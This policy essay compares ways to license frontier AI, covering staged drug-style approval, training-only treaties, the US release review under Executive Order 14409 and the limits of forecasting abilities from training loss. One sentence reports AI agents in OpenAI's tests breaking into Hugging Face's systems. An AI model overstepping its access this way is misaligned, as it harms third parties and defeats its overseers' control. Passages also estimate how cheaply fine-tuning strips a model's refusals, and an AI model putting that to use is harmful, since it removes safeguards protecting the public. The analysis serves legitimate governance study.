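Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the world is ready for drug-style approval of AI, in which the regulator requires tests and can forbid the next step based on the results. One reason is that the product is hard to define. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so evidence about it accumulates. But a model changes when its developer or a customer fine-tunes it, and connecting it to new software can change its abilities even if the weights stay the same. The regulator then has to decide which versions need approval, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about another. The American government has not yet publicly settled even which models its framework covers, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

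European law has the same difficulty with genetically modified crops, and deals with it by defining the product narrowly. If a breeder conventionally crosses two authorised genetically modified maize varieties, the offspring needs its own authorisation as food or feed. Seed companies can work under this rule because they release new varieties slowly, but a developer that updates its model every few weeks could not.

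*Certified Safe* is more lenient after deployment. A developer that fine-tunes its model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator and keep the service running, and some tests would be repeated if the change was significant. The unsigned proposal suggests counting a modified model as new if either the change in its abilities or the computation used to modify it exceeds a set amount. Computation is easier to check, but it is a poor measure of a modification's danger because a little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals.

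A better test would be whether the change undermines something the authority relied on when it gave approval. The developer would need a new approval if further training raised a dangerous ability above the approved level, if it wanted to remove a filter that the approval depended on, or if it began selling fine-tuning access to a model approved only for ordinary hosted use. Connecting the model to powerful new tools could also require a new approval if tests showed a large enough increase in its abilities. A patch that makes the model refuse more requests for help with weapons should need only a notice and a rerun of the main tests.

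This rule can't govern outsiders who modify published weights. The unsigned proposal concedes that a licence for them would be unenforceable, because one person with little computing power can modify the weights and upload them anonymously. The authority therefore has to consider likely modifications before it approves publication.

Carpenter and Ezell regard two problems as more serious than defining the product. One is enforcement, and the other is that regulators don't yet know what the warning signs of an AI catastrophe look like. Drug regulators know to check for liver damage and can measure it well, but the designers of financial stress tests before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug law developed in stages, starting in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products, then adding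 review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

Their criticism applies to any system that relies on testing, and at least as strongly to a single approval before training, when there is no product to test. They also raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, because an unreleased model, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, can still do harm if someone steals it and runs it.

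Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug regulation offers an argument for making developers return for approval at each stage. A company that will need approval for its next product has a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust. Duties that continue after approval have a weaker record. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An authority that wants a particular test done would be wise to ask for it before giving permission.

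### The $5 billion application in stages

The developer would still have to say at the outset that it hopes to publish the model, but the authority would rule only on the training run. On the earlier figures (in billions), the hosted service and fine-tuning are worth 18, with an expected harm of 6, and training costs 5. The run is therefore worth approving even if the authority never allows publication.

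Whether the deployment review justifies the delay depends on how reliably it detects dangerous models. Suppose the expected harm of 6 is a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 60, and the service earns its 18 evenly over 18 months before a better model replaces it, so a month's delay loses a month's earnings. Without a review, the average net gain is 7, as before. A perfect, instant test would keep the model off the market in the one bad case in ten, raising the average to 0.9 × 18 − 5 = 11.2. Each month of waiting reduces that by 0.9, so the review is worthwhile if it takes less than about four and a half months. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, the limit would be a little over two months.

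The authority would also have options between full approval and refusal. If the model turned out to be unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems, the authority could permit the service for a small group first. Third Way suggests giving early access to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

The authority would refuse a later request to publish the weights, for the same reason as under a single approval, but the developer could apply again if the estimate of harm fell.

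Lenders would have to price in at least the one-in-ten chance that the model never goes on sale, plus the risk that a slow review uses up part of its 18 months. They would probably ignore the income from publication, since it is small and the authority might never allow publication.

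## Third view: an international body should control training and leave deployment to states

On the third view, an international body would decide only whether the developer may carry out the $5 billion run. National governments would decide everything after that, including whether the developer may sell access to the model or publish its weights.

### Why training suits a treaty

States will not keep to a treaty for long unless they can check that their rivals do too, and a large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. The most detailed treaty text is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The draft measures data centres in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. It describes a centre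 with the computing power of 100,000 H100s as very hard to conceal, and one with 10,000 as probably within the reach of intelligence services to find. It treats detection as uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be difficult below 100. New chips are easier to track, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

Checking what people do with a finished model is harder than checking training. An inspector would have to read the conversations to know whether a model was helping with homework or with the design of a more dangerous AI. Training differs physically from ordinary use because, with 2025's methods, the chips have to exchange far more data. Inspectors could insist on slow cables between the chips, so that the owner could run a model but not train one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025)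 also describes workable ways to use purpose-built hardware to verify what data centres do, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Martin and Kelly are more hopeful about auditing deployment.

States also disagree more about deployment, which raises questions of free speech, consumer protection and what a chatbot may tell people about their government. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes American and Chinese differences over the values that AI rules should reflect and over the United Nations' role in setting those rules. A treaty confined to training could avoid those differences. It would also be harder to abuse, since the strongest members of a body with no power over deployment could not use it to decide what chatbots may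 say in other countries.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives another reason to leave states as much control as possible. In discussing how states might later relax a cap on training computation, he argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that takes too much of its sovereignty.

But a short treaty may still be hard to sign. ICT4Peace (2026) distinguishes a country's ambition to train frontier models at home from its right to set its own rules on deployment, data and content. That ambition drives the competition that can make a country unwilling to accept outside safety limits. So under the third view, states would keep their consumer law but give up control over training, the activity in which they compete hardest. The United States and China are some way from agreeing to this. In September 2026 they were discussing a proposal to warn each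 other of dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

### Which treaty drafts stop at training

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, called the Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence, does not leave deployment entirely to states. Article I forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. For all other models, the main controls are on training, which the draft defines very broadly as any computation that adjusts a model's weights by a learning method, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs). A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model therefore carries out a training run. The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations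 used.

| Run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run in advance, and an international agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach 10²⁴. In the middle band, the state has to hand over the training code and give the agency supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, though the agency can extend the deadline. This process is very close to a licence application because the agency can refuse the run, although the drafters describe it as reporting without approval.

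Existing models may keep running. Only the drafters' commentary discusses published weights. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They think it is impossible to stop people from using the ones whose weights are already public, but possible to prevent large modifications. No article regulates the publication of a new model trained within the limits. The agency may test such a model to learn whether the limits need changing, but it does not use the tests to decide whether anyone may release the model.

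The treaty would still be broad. To check that nobody is training in secret, inspectors would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025), including clusters that only serve customers. The draft also bans or controls research into better training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why a limit on computation needs this support, citing an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a run at the limit would produce a model that would have taken 81 times as many operations at the start, and dangerous runs would no longer be few or easy to detect.

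Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with the same limits of 10²² and 10²⁴, and would require approval for runs between them. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work, keeps these numbers in the current draft. Scher and colleagues write that controlling training is enough only if the world stops before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, governments would also need to control the use of models, by more invasive means. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly says that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have since built more capable models, including Mythos Preview, which can carry out cyberattacks, so anyone relying on that judgement has to reassess it.

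The clearest example of a treaty limited to training is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends after reviewing earlier proposals. National AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, and states would have to pause any project the institutes found unacceptably risky. The treaty has no approval step for deployment or release. However, the institutes must consider malicious use, and they can't judge that danger without knowing whether the developer will publish the weights, so they would have to ask about release plans they had no power to enforce.

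The main provision of Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023) is a ban on developing models above a set amount of computation, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²¹ operations. The campaign group PauseAI wants one international agency to approve both large training runs and deployments, rather than training runs alone. Belfield would leave both approvals to national regulators and have an international agency certify them.

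### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power has had a division of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors, and the American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial plant. IAEA staff also visit plants to assess how seriously employees take safety, but the national regulator decides whether a plant may run.

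The division works because the two authorities check different things. IAEA inspectors compare the uranium and plutonium that a plant has with what it ought to have, while the national regulator assesses whether the reactor might melt down. Most of the damage from a bad reactor licence falls near the plant, on people whose own government granted the licence, although Chernobyl showed that some can reach other countries. Selling the plant's electricity also doesn't give customers any plutonium.

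With AI, the developer's commercial product and the dangerous material can be the same file. If a state allows a developer to publish its model's weights, anyone can get what the international body was supposed to control. Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of plutonium, because copying them leaves no shortfall in the inventory.

The comparison with the IAEA has two further weaknesses. IAEA inspectors keep track of plutonium through storage and reprocessing after a reactor has produced it. An AI agency that copied them would keep track of the weights after training, but the third view ends the agency's role at that point. The IAEA also has no general power to forbid a country to build a reactor, so an international training licence would be a considerably greater power than the one its supporters cite as a precedent.

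According to Finke, states accepted even the IAEA's inspections only because they feared nuclear war. He thinks they would need a comparable fear of AI to accept similar intrusion. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) instead recommends a body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no inspectors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) thought it was too early to say whether verification, non-proliferation or an international monopoly was the most feasible way to govern AI.

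### A hosted model used across a border

Suppose a company in country A trains a model with the international body's approval, and A's government lets it sell access worldwide. Country B objects to the way the model answers medical questions. B can fine the company's local branch or block the service. The European Union's AI Act similarly keeps systems that break its rules off the EU market. A few people in B will get around the block, but national control works fairly well in this case.

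Leaving deployment to states works badly if a customer in state A uses the model to break into hospital computers in state B. The service is legal in A, and B's rules don't apply to it. B can ask A to tighten its rules, but a treaty that covers only training gives B no right to a decision.

B also can't keep a service running if A wants it stopped. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Other countries' deployment rules made no difference. In practice, leaving hosted deployment to states means leaving much of it to the developer's home state, which is now usually the United States or China. Neither has an authority ready for the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American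 institution clearly owns release decisions and that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risk.

### Weights published in one state

Now suppose A lets the company publish the weights. People in B can download them the same day. B can punish businesses that use the model, but it can't remove the copies, so A has in effect decided for both countries.

The international limits on training cover fine-tuning, but they would do little to help. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. Fine-tuning a one-trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens to strip out its refusals therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft. A limit low enough to catch this would also cover a vast number of harmless projects, and inspectors would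 have no way of finding the people responsible.

An obvious fix is to put open-weight release under international control too and leave the other later steps to states. The treaty would forbid states to let developers publish the weights of a model trained above the threshold without the international body's consent. Whether the body should decide this before or after training is a separate question. None of the treaty drafts above contains such a clause, but it has a better nuclear precedent than the training licence does. In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer their weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and publishing a model's weights transfers them to everyone at once.

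The clause would add only a few decisions a year, and none would be about consumer law or the content of answers. Other states would soon notice a breach, though too late to undo it. The drafters would have to define publication carefully, because a company that sends the weights to 500 customers hasn't published them but has made a leak very likely.

A bigger difficulty is that the repair could deter countries from signing the treaty. Countries without a frontier developer use published models to build services that no foreign company can switch off, and they have had more reason to want such models since June 2026. ICT4Peace regards openness as "what makes sovereignty shareable". These countries would give a veto over publication to a body in which the great powers had a large say. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, for instance, the five permanent members of the UN Security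 Council hold five of the 15 seats on the agency's executive council. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. Guaranteed access to hosted models might therefore persuade some of these countries to join, if they believed the guarantee.

### The $5 billion application under a treaty

The stricter drafts would rule out the application immediately, because a $5 billion run would be thousands of times over their limit of 10²⁴ operations. A run at that limit costs about $560,000, assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

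Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the run could go ahead with audits, and the developer's own government would then decide on deployment and release. In the earlier example, publication brings a gain of 2 billion and an expected harm of 10 billion. Suppose the developer's country receives half of the gain but suffers only a twentieth of the harm, a fraction slightly larger than America's share of the world's population. A government that considers only its own people would compare a gain of 1 billion with a harm of 0.5 billion and allow publication, even though the world as a whole would have an expected net loss of 8 billion.

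If the international body foresees this, it has to value the run and the publication together, at a net −1, and refuse the run. With a veto over publication, it could approve the run and keep the net gain of 7 from the hosted service and fine-tuning. A body with less power over later stages may therefore have to be stricter about training, which is a problem for anyone who supports a narrow treaty on the grounds that it intrudes less.

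The veto would not solve every conflict of this kind. In the one-in-ten case where the hosted model causes a harm of 60, the home government would gain 9 from the service and suffer only 3 of the harm. It might therefore allow the service even after a test revealed the danger, and the developer would not need the international body's approval. Other governments could threaten to shut the company out of their markets, but the effect of that threat would depend on how much of the 9 comes from foreign customers.

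## Fourth view: review models at release and leave training free

On the fourth view, the developer starts its $5 billion run without seeking approval, and the government first examines the model when it is nearly ready for release. The United States already works roughly this way, although its government denies that companies need permission to release a model.

### The case for waiting until release

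Most of the harm that worries governments comes from what people do with a model, such as breaking into a bank, so a model with no users can't cause it. The harm depends on who can use the model and on the filters between those users and the weights. The developer has decided both by launch, so an examiner can then judge them together with the model.

Governments also know, at least in part, how to test a finished model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards so that its testers could look for dangerous abilities that the safeguards might hide. That month the Commerce Department signed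 further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A training permit would also apply to runs that never lead to a product. Suppose a laboratory does ten large experimental runs, one after another, for each model it sells, and each permit takes 30 days. The permits would add 300 days per model, while a single review at the end would add 30. The difference would be smaller if a threshold exempted all but the largest runs, or if one permit covered several runs. But a researcher who wanted to try something unplanned might still have to wait.

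Requiring a permit for training could also reduce competition. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.4% of a $5 billion run but 10% of a $200 million run. An established company would hardly notice the expense, while a challenger might give up. The size of this effect again depends on the threshold, since a challenger with a small enough run would need no permit.

Release reviews can favour incumbents too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small laboratories fear the American review will push customers towards "government-approved" models from the largest companies, which have seen the rules when others have not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the government to publish those rules. The argument about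 incumbents is therefore partly an argument for clear public rules, whichever stage they apply to.

The fourth view also assumes that little can go wrong before release. That is doubtful, because in 2026 AI agents involved in OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up the American review on 2 June 2026, after weeks of argument within his administration. In May Kevin Hassett, one of his economic advisers, had suggested safety reviews like an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American drug regulator, and other officials had to retract the idea, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The order Trump signed was a reduced version of a draft he had withdrawn, according to a Hoover Institution paper.

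*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model still under development will count. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

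The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

All of this is voluntary. Trump's stated policy is to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", and the order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This provision does not ban licensing, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic take two models offline.

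The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the NSA might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In October, Conner noted that the framework was still unpublished.

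Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

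This view favors reviewing the version to be released, because an earlier version may lack the safeguards that customers will encounter. But the government then sees the model when the developer has the least time to change it.

During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. A company that had been using the model for its own research might therefore have to cut back for a month. These restrictions are strong for a system meant to apply only at release, but they begin only when the developer submits the model.

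De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she objects that nobody has defined when the 30-day period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends. She wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and published criteria for choosing trusted partners, of which there were already about 100.

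This is compatible with some secrecy. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long included public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A similar public limit for AI would let a developer predict, before a training run ends, whether the model would need a review.

### GPT-5.6

The best-documented American review took place before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios's source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference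 to Anthropic's Mythos.

OpenAI's own assessment was milder. The company considered Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, better at finding and fixing software flaws than at reliably carrying out a complete attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The preview opened to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI announced it was limiting access at the government's request. It had expected it might need to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day.

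So the public waited 13 days longer than the first partners did, and the order sets no limit on that part of the wait. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He didn't describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the review made the model. Altman approved of government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next one to go more smoothly.

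### Whether the review is really a licence

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the government's voluntary review of models is in practice a licensing system. He concedes that no single step created a licence. But ten days after Trump called the review voluntary, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI accepted a restricted launch it did not want. Conner concludes that every developer now faces an implicit threat, and that the president can in effect set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public gets it, although Congress never gave him that power.

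Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. But he worries about abuse. Under secret rules, he writes, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

Critics on the right describe the system similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

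The White House rejects this account. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official said the June order bars mandatory licensing.

The official is mostly right about the law, since no federal statute requires a company to get consent before it releases a model. But the order only declines to authorise licensing, and the Commerce Department had just shown that it could remove a model by other means. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman two days before the preview, and a source told Axios that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A company would find it hard to treat a request from him as optional.

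Conner therefore describes the practice better than the White House does, though two companies in one month are thin evidence of a permanent system. The practice also gives developers a poor licence, because it has no published conditions, developers have no clear protection against losing it, and the government denies giving OpenAI the go-ahead that the company received.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties at roughly the same moment, when a developer first makes a general-purpose model available on the EU market, whether or not it charges for it. The developer may launch without approval once it believes it complies, and the European Commission can investigate later. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers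 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Several of these duties apply during development. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before the run ends. It must also assess risks arising from the model's development, protect the weights and hardware against attack, and document how it trained the model. A developer can't do all of this in the week before launch. But a developer that never offers its model in Europe can avoid these duties, even if the training run was very dangerous.

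China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The regulator examines these filings before launch, so in practice they work much like a deployment approval.

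The Chinese rules also affect training, because companies have to show that their data came from lawful sources. Under a 2024 technical document, companies were to reject a data source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. China followed that document with a national standard, in force since November 2025. Much of the content that counts as harmful is political, so passing the Chinese review is weak evidence that a model is free of the dangers that worry American officials.

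A government can leave training free of permits and still influence how developers train by requiring evidence at launch that they can collect only during training. A developer that ignores this requirement during training won't be able to sell the model, so developers that want to sell have a strong reason to comply.

### Bills in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would move control to the earliest stage of development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A company could break the law long before it had anything to release. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would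 also apply during development.

The bipartisan Frontier Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, told Nolan that this work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Her objection concerns who reviews models and how openly, not whether review should start before training.

Other proposals fall in between. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would require independent audits and security testing. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, as De Mooy notes, so a developer would know before a run whether the rules would cover the model.

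None of these proposals has become law, and any bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Trump opposes federal legislation. At the end of September he instead obtained a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They promised independent audits and internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). The commitment covers an earlier stage than the June order, because a company can monitor a model long before release. But the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

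### The $5 billion application without a training permit

The developer needs no permit to train its model. It spends the 5 billion and has the model reviewed shortly before launch. As before, the hosted service and fine-tuning would earn 18 billion over 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance of causing 60 billion in harm. A perfect test that took a month would raise the average net gain from 7 billion to 10.3 billion.

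A permit before training would add its own delay. If it took two months and a rival's better model still replaced this one on the same date, the developer would lose two months of sales, which would reduce the average gain by another 1.8. The permit is worth having only if it prevents more harm than that.

It might do so by improving security. Suppose a thief with the weights would cause a harm of 60, and the authority makes the developer take precautions that cut the chance of theft from 5% to 1%. That prevents an expected harm of 2.4, so the permit is worth the wait if the precautions cost less than 0.6. If the chance of theft was only 2% to begin with, the permit prevents an expected harm of 0.6 and isn't worth the wait. A permit could also stop a project that a late reviewer would approve only because the training money was already spent. But in this example the choice between the second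 and fourth views depends mostly on how dangerous the model is before release.

The American review is voluntary, so the developer also has to decide whether to submit the model. A full 30-day review would cost it about 1 in lost sales, unless it could use the time to prepare the launch. A suspension as long as June's (18 days by Rasser's count, 19 by De Mooy's) would cost about 0.6. Even if the developer were certain that skipping the review would lead to a suspension of that length, lost sales alone would not persuade it to volunteer. It would volunteer because it can't know beforehand how long a suspension will last or how many customers will leave during it.

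A review that also covered publication would again prevent the developer from publishing the weights, which it could do without any review under the present framework.

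## How much can be known about a model before it is trained

An authority that decides everything before training, as the first view requires, has to rely on forecasts, while one that decides on deployment after training, as the second view requires, can test the model. The benefit of waiting depends on what the authority needs to know. Developers can fairly accurately forecast a model's training loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. Their forecasts of its test scores are much less accurate, and nobody has a good method for forecasting how much the model would help someone who wanted to do serious harm.

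### Training loss

During the initial run, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower one. (Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.)

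Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation. A common form of the scaling law is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where C is the number of operations in the run and E is the loss that would remain however large the run was. The developer estimates E, A and b from small runs.

Suppose runs of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations give losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. These fit the formula with E = 0.60, which leaves removable losses of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32. Each tenfold increase in computation leaves 80% of the removable loss, so *b* is about 0.097. A run of 10²⁸ operations is two tenfold increases beyond the largest of these, so its removable loss would be 0.32 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.20, and its forecast loss is about 0.80. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, that run would cost about $5.6 billion, and the three smaller runs would cost about $62 million in total.

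The forecast holds only if the developer uses the same methods in the large run as in the small ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, examines figures for 13 models that OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

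This doesn't refute the scaling law, which relates loss to computation and not to dates. OpenAI's staff may have seen the change coming in small runs. But an authority that had only the published trend would have got even the loss badly wrong, so it should ask an applicant for the results of its small runs. (Some caution is in order about the size of the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that it is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used little text, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.)

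### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns a dangerous technique, and the probability the model typically gives the right token in those passages rises from 5% to 37%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0002, far less than the error in any forecast of overall loss.

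Long tasks add a second difficulty. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave real examples in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use loss as a shared measure of progress. He set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

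| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An authority that knew only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 as the most capable of the four and been unable to tell the other three apart. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. An authority needs the upper bound to decide whether a model is safe enough.

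Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction of text is the main source of progress in AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss, on OpenAI's measure, falls to about 0.68–0.70. But he adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them yet, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If he can't list the abilities of his company's next models, a regulator is unlikely to be able to.

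### Gains after the initial run

o1 and o3 outscored GPT-4o because OpenAI gave them much more reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with answers that a computer can check. This is post-training, so it comes after the run that the scaling law describes. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

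According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the industry's best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models spread. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted little more than half of the later gain.

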